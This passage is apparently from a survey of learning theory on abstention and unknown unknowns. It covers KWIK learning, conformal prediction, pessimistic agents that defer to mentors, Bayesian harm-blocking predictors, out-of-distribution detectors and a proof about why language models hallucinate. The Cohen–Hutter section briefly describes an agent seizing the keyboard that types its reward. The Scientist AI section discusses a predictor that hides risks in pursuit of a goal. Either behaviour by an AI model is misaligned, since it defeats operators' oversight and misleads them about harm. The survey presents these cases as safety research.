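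Over T rounds, the learner can keep its mistakes on the order of T^μ and its extra abstentions on the order of T^(1−μ), for any μ between 0 and 1. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on both rates at once, even if the data come from a fixed random source. Their guarantee holds even if no hypothesis is right about everything, but the learner can still make confident errors, and the guarantee doesn't specify when they occur.

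Another approach assigns a loss to abstaining. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) gives the learner K pairs, each with a rule for predicting and a rule for when to abstain. A wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, and an abstention incurs a loss of c. The learner sees the label only when it predicts, the opposite of KWIK. For example, a voice assistant that says it doesn't understand never finds out whether its best guess was right.

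In the version with arbitrary, even adversarial, data, they prove that the learner's expected total cost exceeds that of the best pair by at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K). With 1,000 pairs, 100,000 rounds and an abstention cost of 0.2, the difference is at most about 1,200, or 0.012 per round. The guarantee holds whatever the pairs are. If one of them always abstains, the learner's average cost can't be much above 0.2, however bad the others are. But the guarantee limits only the total cost, so a learner may answer despite a known risk of error if answering has a lower expected cost than abstaining.

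### A fixed error rate

Conformal prediction doesn't need a correct hypothesis or even a good one. It relies on exchangeability, as Vovk's tests for a stable source do. To get the right answer 90% of the time, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. Train any predictor.
2. Take 99 new labeled examples, and give each one a score for how badly the predictor fits its label.
3. Find the 90th smallest of these scores.
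4. For a new input, output every label whose score would be no higher than that.

If the new example and the other 99 are exchangeable, the score of the new example's true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the output includes the true label. An output with several labels is in effect an "I don't know".

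The 90% guarantee is an average over all inputs, so the errors can all fall in one region. Suppose a clinic uses the threshold at 8 as its predictor, and 8% of its patients get doses above 9.5. The score is 0 if the threshold gives the right label and 1 if it doesn't. If 8 of the 99 examples have a score of 1, the 90th smallest score is 0, so the method always outputs the threshold's label and never "I don't know". It is right for 92% of patients, which is above the guaranteed 90%, but wrong for every patient who takes more than 9.5.

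The designer could calibrate the method separately for high doses. If about 92% of the doses above 9 were harmful, for example, the method would stop using the threshold there. But the designer would already have to suspect a problem at high doses. The average also includes cases in which the method outputs both labels and so can't be wrong. If it does so half the time, up to 20% of its single-label answers can be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

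### Strange inputs with familiar labels

Other guarantees drop the assumption that new inputs resemble old ones. In PQ learning, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, P is the source of the training inputs and Q is a possibly very different source of test inputs. The learner may reject inputs, but it must reject few from P and make few errors on the test inputs it accepts. The basic version still assumes that a single rule from the class labels the inputs from both sources. A PQ learner that considers only thresholds may therefore accept a dose of 10 and give it the wrong label, as the KWIK learner did.

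Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, consider the same setting as Edelman and Goel, in which an adversary can insert any number of inputs into an otherwise random stream. The learner can abstain on an inserted input without penalty, but abstaining on a normal one counts as a separate type of error. The learner sees the true label after every round.

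If inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, an adversary could force an unlimited number of mistakes from a learner that cannot abstain, even if the learner's class of thresholds contains the truth. The adversary can always choose an input between the highest one labeled 0 and the lowest one labeled 1, where either label is still possible.

Earlier work had solved the problem for learners that know the source of the normal inputs. Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, doesn't need to know it. The algorithm works for any class with a finite VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Over T rounds, it makes on the order of T^(3α) wrong predictions and d²T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, where the designer chooses α from 0 to 1/3. The table shows these bounds for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor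 d².

| α | Wrong predictions | Wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 32 | 316,000 |
| 1/6 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 31,600 |

This guarantee holds if the adversary chooses its inputs in advance. For linear classifiers and some other classes, Yu and Blanchard prove a similar guarantee against an adversary that reacts to the learner. They also show that some trade-off is unavoidable. For one class with a VC dimension of 1, an adversary can make any learner produce at least T^α/32 wrong predictions or T^(1−α)/2 wrongful abstentions on average, where T is the number of rounds and α is any number between 0 and 1. With a million rounds and α = 1/2, that is about 31 wrong predictions or 500 wrongful abstentions.

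All of these results assume realizability, meaning that a fixed rule from the class labels every input, including those the adversary inserts. The adversary can choose a strange input but can't give it a label that contradicts the rule. If the real drug stops helping above 9.5, the theorem gives no guarantee for a learner limited to thresholds. The learner would at least receive the labels, which could show that the class was wrong.

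### A prior that is wrong by a bounded factor

AI safety researchers have also looked for weaker versions of realizability. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, discusses KWIK as one way to build predictors that can tell when they may be unreliable. A condition proposed by Taylor, the first author of MIRI's 2016 agenda, applies to learners with a prior. Let Q(f) be the learner's prior probability that f is the target function, and let P(f) be the true probability. The condition is that for some number k,

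Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f.

The prior may thus be wrong, but it can't underestimate any function's probability by more than a factor of k. Suppose the learner would fail with probability at most δ if Q were right. For simplicity, assume that it either always or never fails on a given function, and let F be the set of functions on which it fails. Summing the condition over F gives P(F) ≤ k × Q(F) ≤ kδ. If k is 1,000 and the designer wants to guarantee a true failure rate of at most 1%, δ can be at most 1 in 100,000.

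This is weaker than assuming that the prior is exactly right, but it still assumes there are no unknown unknowns. If the bar owner assigns zero probability to a bar without a peacemaker, and the true probability is 1%, no value of k satisfies the condition, because 0.01/k is always greater than zero. If the learner omits functions with a total true probability of ν, the bound becomes kδ + ν. A more cautious learner can reduce δ, but it can't reduce ν without adding some of the missing functions to its class.

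### What each guarantee means by "I don't know"

The table compares these guarantees with the original one. It leaves out infra-Bayesianism, which needs only a true partial hypothesis, and testable learning, which checks some of its assumptions about the inputs before it answers.

| Guarantee | Assumption it keeps | What "I don't know" means |
|---|---|---|
| KWIK: accurate answers, limited abstentions | The class contains the truth | The surviving hypotheses disagree |
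| Agnostic KWIK: answers within about 2Δ | Some hypothesis is within a known Δ of the truth | The surviving hypotheses are too far apart |
| Limited mistakes (Zhang and Chaudhuri) | Some hypothesis is wrong on at most l inputs | The learner can't afford to risk a mistake here |
| Few mistakes, few extra abstentions (Gangrade and colleagues) | The class includes a rule that always abstains | The surviving rules all abstain, or the learner is collecting a label at random |
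| Low total cost (Cortes and colleagues) | None about the data; the best pair may be poor | The learner is following a pair that abstains here |
| Conformal prediction: a fixed average error rate | Old and new examples are exchangeable | More than one label fits |
| PQ learning and AbstainBoost: few errors on strange inputs | One rule in the class labels all inputs | The input may be too unlike the normal ones |
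| Bounded ratio: failure rate of at most kδ | The prior underestimates no function by more than a factor of k | The risk of error is too high by the learner's own prior |

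## What follows for agents that face unknown unknowns?

When a learner only makes predictions, its mistakes don't affect which cases it sees next. An agent acts on its predictions, and its actions determine what it observes. It can therefore hold a false belief that its observations will never contradict, even if it records every outcome.

Suppose an agent chooses doses of the drug that helps from 8 to 9.5 and sees every result, but considers only hypotheses in which the drug helps at every dose above some threshold. Once a dose of 10 has failed, the agent wrongly rules out a dose of 9 as well, so it never prescribes 9 and never finds out that it works. If the agent had instead believed that a dose of 10 helps, it would have learned otherwise from the first patient to take it. An agent that sees its results will correct a false belief that an action helps once it tries the action, though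 perhaps only after doing harm, but it may never correct a false belief that an action doesn't help.

### Optimism about the unknown

The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is to make the unknown attractive. An algorithm called R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, works as follows:

1. Count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Call a pair of state and action "known" after m tries.
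2. Build a model in which known pairs behave as they have so far, and every unknown pair leads to the highest possible reward forever.
3. Follow the best plan in that model.

If the plan stays among known state-action pairs, it is close to the best plan available. Otherwise it soon leads to an unknown pair, and the agent learns something. With 100 states, 4 actions and m = 50, the agent tries unknown pairs at most 20,000 times. Li and colleagues replaced the counting with a KWIK learner, so ⊥ marks what is unknown. Their navigation agent was similarly optimistic in assuming that unknown edges had a cost of 0.

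This works if the agent can recover from a bad choice. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. A familiar action that gives a reward of 0.8 at every step is worth 8 in total. An R-max agent values an unknown action at 10, so it tries it. If the action gives no reward once and the agent can then go back to the familiar one, the agent loses 0.8. If the action destroys the agent, it loses all 8. An agent that sets out to try 100 unknown actions, each with a 1% chance of destroying it, has a 63% chance of being destroyed.

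Optimism can also make a false hypothesis class more dangerous. After the failure at dose 10, the remaining threshold hypotheses make different predictions about a dose of 15, so an optimistic agent tries 15. When that fails, it tries 20. Each harmful dose rules out more of the lower thresholds, and the agent concludes that it needs a higher dose.

Being more careful about when to explore doesn't solve the problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Whatever rule the agent uses, there is a world in which it has at least a 50% chance of picking the bad action.

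Most of the theory avoids dealing with such cases. Some proofs assume that the agent restarts at regular intervals, and others that it can get from any state to any other. A third approach compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent that has entered Hell performs perfectly from then on, because every action there is equally bad.

### Do the formalisms leave out the unknown?

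Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that assumptions like these keep reinforcement learning from dealing with unknown unknowns. They object to several of its conventions:

- The agent will work in the same environment it trained in, and that environment won't change.
- Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, harm that comes 1,000 steps later has about 0.004% of the weight of the same harm now.
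- Methods that maximize average reward avoid discounting, but their proofs often assume ergodicity, which implies that no failure is permanent.
- Life consists of separate episodes. A robot that wears out its motors to finish a task faster pays nothing for it in the next episode.

Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues argue that this usually passes the problem to the designer. For example, one extension lets the probabilities in the environment vary within limits that the designer must specify. They also doubt that better generalization is enough. A neural network may classify an unfamiliar mushroom as edible because its features lie between those of edible species, but a sensible forager would not eat it.

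The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between measurable risk and deeper uncertainty, holding that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues ask what basis a cave dweller would have for estimating the year someone would invent the graphics chip. Friedman's claim covers only events that a person can conceive of, so it doesn't settle what to do about events the person can't conceive of.

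Their own model is biological evolution, which produces many ways of living without predicting which will succeed, and the failures die out. Its products can be remarkably robust. Zebra mussels from Europe, for example, spread rapidly after reaching the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. But this strategy protects life as a whole better than it protects any one species. Trilobites died out after flourishing for more than 200 million years. Evolution depends on fatal mistakes happening, so it is no help to an agent that must avoid its first one. Their example of an aircraft that carries more fuel than it needs suits a single agent better, since the extra fuel helps in many emergencies that nobody has listed.

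The critique describes common practice well but doesn't hold for all of the theory. Cohen and Hutter had already designed an agent in 2020 without assuming that its environment is ergodic or stays the same.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter let the agent's world-models depend on the entire history of its actions and observations. The agent gives each model ν in a countable class a prior weight w(ν). At each step, it considers only the most probable models that together hold more than a share β of the posterior. For each plan, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts, then chooses the plan for which this value is highest.

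Suppose there are three models and two actions, with values between 0 and 1:

| Model | Posterior weight | Value of a new action | Value of the usual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 7% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that averages over all three models values the new action at about 0.85 and takes it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only models A and B. It also takes the new action, because the worst-case value under those models is 0.6. With β = 0.98, it also has to consider model C, under which the new action is worthless, so it takes the usual action.

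A pessimist of this kind would explore very little, so it also has a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can choose an action in its place. The agent keeps a second set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. At each step, it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random from its posteriors and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the mentor's value is 0.8 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent defers with probability 15%. It always defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

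Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. The agent can also do better. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of one half, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1.

### The theorem about unprecedented events

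Their main safety result concerns any event E that depends only on the history so far and the next action. For example, E might be "the agent does something that will poison a river". With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)),

the agent never makes E happen for the first time. Either E never happens, or the mentor chose the action that first made it happen. Here μ is the true world-model, and c_E compares its prior weight with that of a second model, μ_E. The proof goes roughly like this:

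1. Let μ_E be a copy of μ with one change: once E has happened, the reward is zero forever. Define c_E as w(μ_E)/w(μ).
2. Until E happens, the two models give the same probabilities to everything the agent observes. No data can favor one over the other, so the posterior weight of μ_E stays at c_E times that of μ.
3. Bad luck can lower the posterior weight of μ, but the chance that it ever falls to a fraction f of w(μ) is at most f.
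4. With at least the probability in the theorem, the weight of μ_E therefore stays above 1 − β. The other models then hold less than β between them, so the group must include μ_E.
5. Any action that causes E now has a worst-case value of zero. If some plan has a higher worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w(μ) is 0.001 and c_E is 0.01, the agent needs β = 0.9999999 to be 99% safe. With β = 0.99, the formula's lower bound on the probability of safety is −999, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could take all the actions for a while, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If its weight rises to 0.5 in that time, β = 0.99995 is enough for 99% safety.

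The theorem requires realizability because w(μ) is zero if the class omits the true model, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. The class must also contain μ_E, so it needs a model that can detect whether an action brings about E. If the class consists of the models that a computer can run within some time limit, the theorem covers only events that a computer can recognize within a related limit.

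A variation on the proof shows that the second condition matters more for safety. Suppose every model in the class has a twin that copies it until E happens and then predicts zero reward, and that each twin has 1% of the prior weight of its original. Until E happens, each twin makes the same predictions as its original, so the twins together hold 1/101 of the posterior. With β = 0.991, the group must then include at least one twin, and the agent won't cause E on its own. This is true even if all the models are wrong about everything else. But if E is a catastrophe that no model in the class can represent, the class contains no such twins, and this kind of pessimism doesn't protect against E.

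Unlike most safety methods, the theorem lets designers choose a class and a value of β without naming the catastrophe. A given β covers every event whose c_E is large enough, all at once, because the proof fails only if the weight of the one true model falls too far. The mentor doesn't have to recognize the catastrophe either, as long as the mentor wouldn't cause it. The theorem covers even harm that appears years later, because μ_E sets the reward to zero as soon as the agent takes the fatal action, so the delay doesn't cause the loss to be discounted.

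Cohen and Hutter also describe, informally, an agent whose reward is a number that someone types on a keyboard. In one model, the agent gets whatever number is typed, and in another, it gets a reward for satisfying its operators. The two models predict the same rewards as long as the operators type honestly. An ordinary Bayesian agent could find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard to see which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because it would earn little under the second model. Cohen and Hutter call the argument plausible but not settled.

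Pessimism also has a drawback, because it doesn't distinguish between bad and good events. The agent is as unlikely to be the first to cure a disease as to be the first to cause an epidemic, if its class can represent both and the mentor does neither. The agent is also a mathematical ideal, which Cohen and Hutter say is tractable only with very simple model classes.

The theorem partly answers Lehman and colleagues. It shows that a formal agent can avoid disasters that nobody specified, without assuming that every mistake is reversible. It doesn't answer their objection that Bayesian methods require someone to define the space of possible hypotheses.

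### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Other researchers have tried to do without a class of world-models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor but no way to see how risky its actions are. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the entire run. The agent aims for a chance nearly as high as the mentor's.

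Plaut and colleagues require the agent's extra risk over the whole run to approach zero as the run gets longer, and the share of steps at which it asks for help to approach zero too. Their limit on risk is much stricter than the usual standard, which lets an agent make any number of mistakes as long as their average loss approaches zero. An agent with a 0.1% risk at each step has a low average risk, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is only about 1 in 22,000.

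They make an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor approved an action in one situation, then taking the same action in a similar situation is almost as safe as following the mentor there. In symbols,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where μ is now the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π is the mentor's policy and L is some fixed number. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually call for similar treatment.

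This assumption isn't enough by itself. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks for help at a share of steps that shrinks to zero can be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. A good agent exists if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense.

The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues gives a general way to build such an agent. It starts with an ordinary algorithm that learns to imitate the mentor, and adds a check:

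1. Let the ordinary algorithm propose an action.
2. Look for an earlier situation within a distance ε of this one in which the agent asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
3. If there is none, ask the mentor and do what the mentor does.
4. If there is one, take the proposed action. Ask the mentor occasionally anyway, at random, so that the algorithm keeps learning.

When the agent acts alone, the mentor has approved the same action in a situation at most ε away. By local generalization, a wrong action therefore adds at most L × ε to the risk. Suppose situations differ along one dimension, L is 1 and the run has a million steps. With the paper's settings, ε is 0.001 and the agent makes about 32,000 random queries. If the class of policies is so simple that an adversary could force only one mistake from a learner that always sees the right answer, the agent makes about 32 mistakes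 on average, which together add at most about 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Over a hundred million steps, this limit falls to 1 percentage point.

Local generalization limits how bad each mistake is, but the agent also relies on realizability to limit how many it makes. If the mentor's policy is not in the class, the ordinary algorithm may never learn to imitate it. Suppose it keeps making mistakes on 1% of steps. Over a million steps, that is 10,000 mistakes, each with up to a 0.001 risk of catastrophe, so a catastrophe could be almost certain.

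Assuming that the class contains the mentor's policy is often more reasonable than assuming that it contains the true world, since a driving instructor's habits, for example, are simpler than a city. But local generalization is also an assumption about the world, and it fails where a small difference matters a lot. If the mentor has approved a dose of 9.4 and ε is 0.5, the agent will prescribe 9.6 without asking, although the drug stops helping at 9.5. The agent would ask about a dose of 12, which the threshold learner answered with confidence. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the situation would place two cases like 9.4 and 9.6 far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description or the value of L, but it must be able to measure exactly how far a new situation is from earlier ones, an ability they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody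 has.

The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of dimensions, because the agent has to cover the space of situations. With constants left out, the formula for a million steps has the agent query at random on 3% of steps in one dimension, 53% in ten and 93% in a hundred. The paper acknowledges that its bounds for many dimensions are only barely better than asking all the time, and suggests that starting with recorded examples would help.

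Its main new result covers reward as well as safety. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor approaches zero, even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then act separately, so an agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven falls short at every later step. The agent never observes its risks, so its safety guarantee has to hold for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization. One such pattern is the chance of ending up in worse states than the mentor would, so they can use the safety guarantee to prove the one about reward.

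As they describe it, an earlier method Kosoy published in 2019 can do better than a poor mentor. It requires that the mentor take only safe actions and sometimes take the best one, and it assumes a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one.

All these agents depend on the mentor's judgment. In a situation that nobody anticipated, the mentor may know no better than the agent what to do. An agent that asks about a new mushroom and follows bad advice has still met the theorems' standard, because that standard is only what the mentor would have done.

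### A cautious committee

Another proposal leaves the agent as it is and has a separate predictor check its actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the predictor to a committee whose members each have a theory of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. In a vote on whether an action is harmful, the majority may outvote the member who is right, but if the committee goes by the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk.

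Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the predictor ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The predictor blocks an action if any kept theory gives a probability of harm above some limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory is always kept. If it is, the highest probability of harm given by any kept theory is never below the true risk. With a prior weight of 0.001 and δ = 0.01, α must be less than 0.00001.

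The proof requires the true theory to have some prior weight. The paper notes that when the data are independent draws from a fixed source, the theories closest to the truth can take its place. But the bound would then limit only the risk that those theories predict, and their closeness is measured on the observations so far. If no patient has taken more than 9 units of the drug, a theory with a threshold at 8 can fit the data perfectly and predict no harm at 10.

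Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game with ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has a list of ten visible features, and its average reward depends on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The predictor starts with all 1,024 possible hidden lists equally likely, so the true list is always in its hypothesis class.

Over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the predictor blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the predictor blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the predictor did about as well as a simple one that averages over all the theories. So even though the test was designed to satisfy realizability, it showed no clear gain from relying on the theory that assigns the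 highest probability of harm.

An agent that was allowed to take any action with up to a 10% risk of an explosion died often, even when its predictor had the true probabilities. Twenty-five actions in a row with a 10% risk each would be fatal about 93% of the time. A designer therefore has to set the risk limit for each action according to how many actions the agent will take.

The paper lists the need for a complete theory as an open problem and suggests looking for bounds that require only partial explanations, much as a cautious person can describe what could go wrong without describing the whole world. Such bounds might not need a prior that gives weight to a correct model of everything. Infra-Bayesian learners use partial hypotheses for a similar reason.

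### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) develops the committee into a plan for an entire AI system, called Scientist AI, that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories of cause and effect that explain the data, and its inference machine would use them to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. People could use it for research, or to block an AI agent's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

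Under the plan, every question has a unique correct probability "according to the world model", and more computing power brings the system's answers closer to it. The system is also supposed to show a lack of confidence by giving probabilities that aren't close to 0 or 1. This works when the theories disagree. But if they all leave out the same danger, they can agree on a probability close to 0, and more computing power would only bring the system's answer closer to that number.

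Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish these two standards. They write Pₙ for the ideal Bayesian posterior after n pieces of data, and P\* for the true source of the data. They call a predictor honest if it approximates Pₙ and doesn't adjust its answers to influence what happens next. They state that Pₙ can be mistaken because of misspecification, a bad prior or too little data.

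Their theorem is about a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that hides risks in pursuit of some goal. They show that the probability of this is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favors some over others. The second is the factor by which training can raise that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, because hiding a serious plan takes many coordinated errors and training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

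The theorem doesn't assume that the class contains the truth, but it measures harm by Pₙ instead of P\*. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether Pₙ reflects the relevant hazards. Their system also withholds an answer when it predicts that answering would raise the risk of harm too much compared with saying nothing. A hazard that none of its hypotheses represents would not raise the predicted risk, so the system would still answer.

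## Can current AI systems reliably flag novelty?

In practice, engineers would build a predictor like Scientist AI from neural networks, the technology behind today's image classifiers and language models. The proofs about abstention don't cover these networks, so we have to judge them by tests. "Flagging novelty" can also mean three different abilities:

- A system may abstain when it lacks a fact, such as a stranger's birthday.
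- It may detect an input unlike its training data, such as an X-ray among photographs of animals.
- It may recognize that its whole picture of a subject is wrong, as a physicist could have done in 1831, when neither theory of light explained the dark lines in the spectrum.

Researchers have often tested whether AI systems can abstain and detect unusual inputs. The results are mixed and provide little evidence about whether a system can recognize that its whole model is wrong.

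### What a network has instead of a hypothesis class

A neural network is a long formula with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the fixed form of that formula, and training gradually changes the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis class is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute.

A large network can fit almost any labels, so a learner that predicted only when every function fitting the data agreed would nearly always abstain, as it did with the class of all functions. Real networks still do well on new photographs because training tends to produce some of these functions and not others. The architecture, training data and training procedure together act as a hypothesis class and a prior. Nobody can write this effective class down, so nobody can check whether it contains the true function.

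Training also produces only one function, just as the ordinary learner in the navigation problem fitted a single set of weights. A classifier's "I don't know" usually means that some score fell below a threshold. A language model produces the words "I don't know", like any other words, when training has made them probable after that kind of question. In both cases, abstention is learned, and nothing guarantees that it occurs where the system would otherwise be wrong.

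A standard classifier has no output for "none of these". It computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If an image gets a score of 8 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is e⁸/(e⁸ + e²), or about 99.8%. A photograph of an airplane also gets two scores, and if they are 8 and 2, the classifier assigns "cat" the same 99.8% probability.

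### Two early failures

In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, a common type whose formula consists of many linear pieces, this kind of confidence can grow with distance from the training data.

1. Start at a training example and move away from it in a straight line. After some distance, the line stays within a single linear piece.
2. Within that piece, the score of each category changes at a constant rate.
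3. Unless the highest rates are exactly equal, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and the top category's probability approaches 1.

With two categories, a gap of 1 gives 73% confidence, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The threshold learner made a similar error at dose 10.

Another approach is to train a generative model to estimate how probable each image is and flag the improbable ones, but this can miss unfamiliar images. Also in 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they had learned from.

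A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how this can happen. A typical run of 100 flips has about 60 heads, but the most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would rightly suspect a different coin, but a detector that flags only unusually improbable sequences would accept that sequence.

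### Detectors that measure something else

Many detectors have followed, and most of them use a classifier trained only on familiar data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that small repairs can't fix this approach. Some of these detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty among the familiar labels. Others measure the distance between an image's features (the numbers in the network's next-to-last layer) and those of the training images. Neither quantity shows whether the image comes from a new source.

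One test of detectors that measure uncertainty used 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Each detector was set to accept 95% of the familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of the novel ones. Accepting 95% of images at random would have let through 95% of the novel ones, so the detectors did better than chance overall, but they missed most of the images they should have flagged. They did no better than chance on images of striped textures, which the classifiers labeled as confidently as familiar images.

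The same detectors also flag familiar images that are merely ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. If we pick one such photograph and one novel image at random, the novel image gets the higher uncertainty score only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Detectors that rely on a classifier's features have a different weakness, because the classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to learn how dogs differ from cats, and a standard detector ranked a dog as more novel than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time.

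A larger network has richer features, so they also measured how well an ideal detector could do with those features. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from one of the largest networks, trained on internet-scale data, the classifier had more than 5% error on a difficult set of novel images. They call this error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might separate some of the images it got wrong. The practical detectors did worse, in large part because they had no way to select the right features. Choosing the best features for one kind of novel image improved detection of that kind but made others harder to detect. As in the theory of detection, a detector needs some assumption about what the novel data will look like.

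The experiments also provide some evidence on whether disagreement among networks indicates novelty. Bayesian methods treat the weights as uncertain, and this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. If it measured novelty, no input would count as novel to a system with unlimited familiar data. In a test with three categories, Li, Lu and colleagues found that a Bayesian detector got worse with more training data, until it did about as poorly as a single fitted network. But they treated only the last layer's weights as uncertain, so the test doesn't show how well an ensemble of separately trained networks would do.

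Showing the network some novel images during training helps it flag only similar ones. In one experiment, a classifier learned to sort images into keyboards, porcupines and "other", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". It then correctly put bottles and cans under "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The "other" category is a catch-all hypothesis, but the classifier learned its likelihood from cups and skyscrapers.

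A related method trains the network to be unsure about a large set of outlier images. This improved detection on most datasets with new categories, but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. This loss matters because a hospital that receives scans from a new machine would usually prefer a system that reads them correctly to one that flags them all.

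The same problems occur with text. One language model was 96.3% accurate at classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar text, the detectors accepted more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another. Accepting 95% of all examples at random would work about as well. The second result matters more, because that dataset pairs questions with sentences, which is a different task. The first dataset uses the same three labels as the model, so confident answers there may well be right.

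These findings mainly concern classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Broader training changes the problem, because a network trained on airplanes as well as cats and dogs can label an airplane instead of having to flag it as novel. Li, Lu and colleagues report that training on many categories generally improves detection, because the network learns more of the features that distinguish new things. On the hardest images, detection improved very slowly with size. But broader training also leaves fewer things novel to the system, which may help its users more than better detection would.

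### Why language models guess

Large language models have the broadest training of any AI systems, yet they often invent an answer instead of admitting they don't have one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces these plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, to both stages of training.

In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Suppose for simplicity that everything in the collection is true. Let V be the set of valid statements that the model might produce and E the set of plausible errors. Now imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training source and half are random errors. The model can take this quiz by accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

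model's error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the probability that the training source gives them. The proof is short:

1. Half the quiz is valid text and half is errors. Twice the error rate on the quiz is therefore the share of valid text that the model rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts.
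2. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors that the model accepts is therefore at most the total probability that it gives to them.
3. The share of valid text that the model rejects is at most δ more than the total probability that the model gives to everything it rejects. Part of that probability belongs to errors. The rest belongs to at most |V| valid statements with a probability of at most 1/|E| each.
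4. Adding these up, twice the error rate on the quiz is at most the model's own error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

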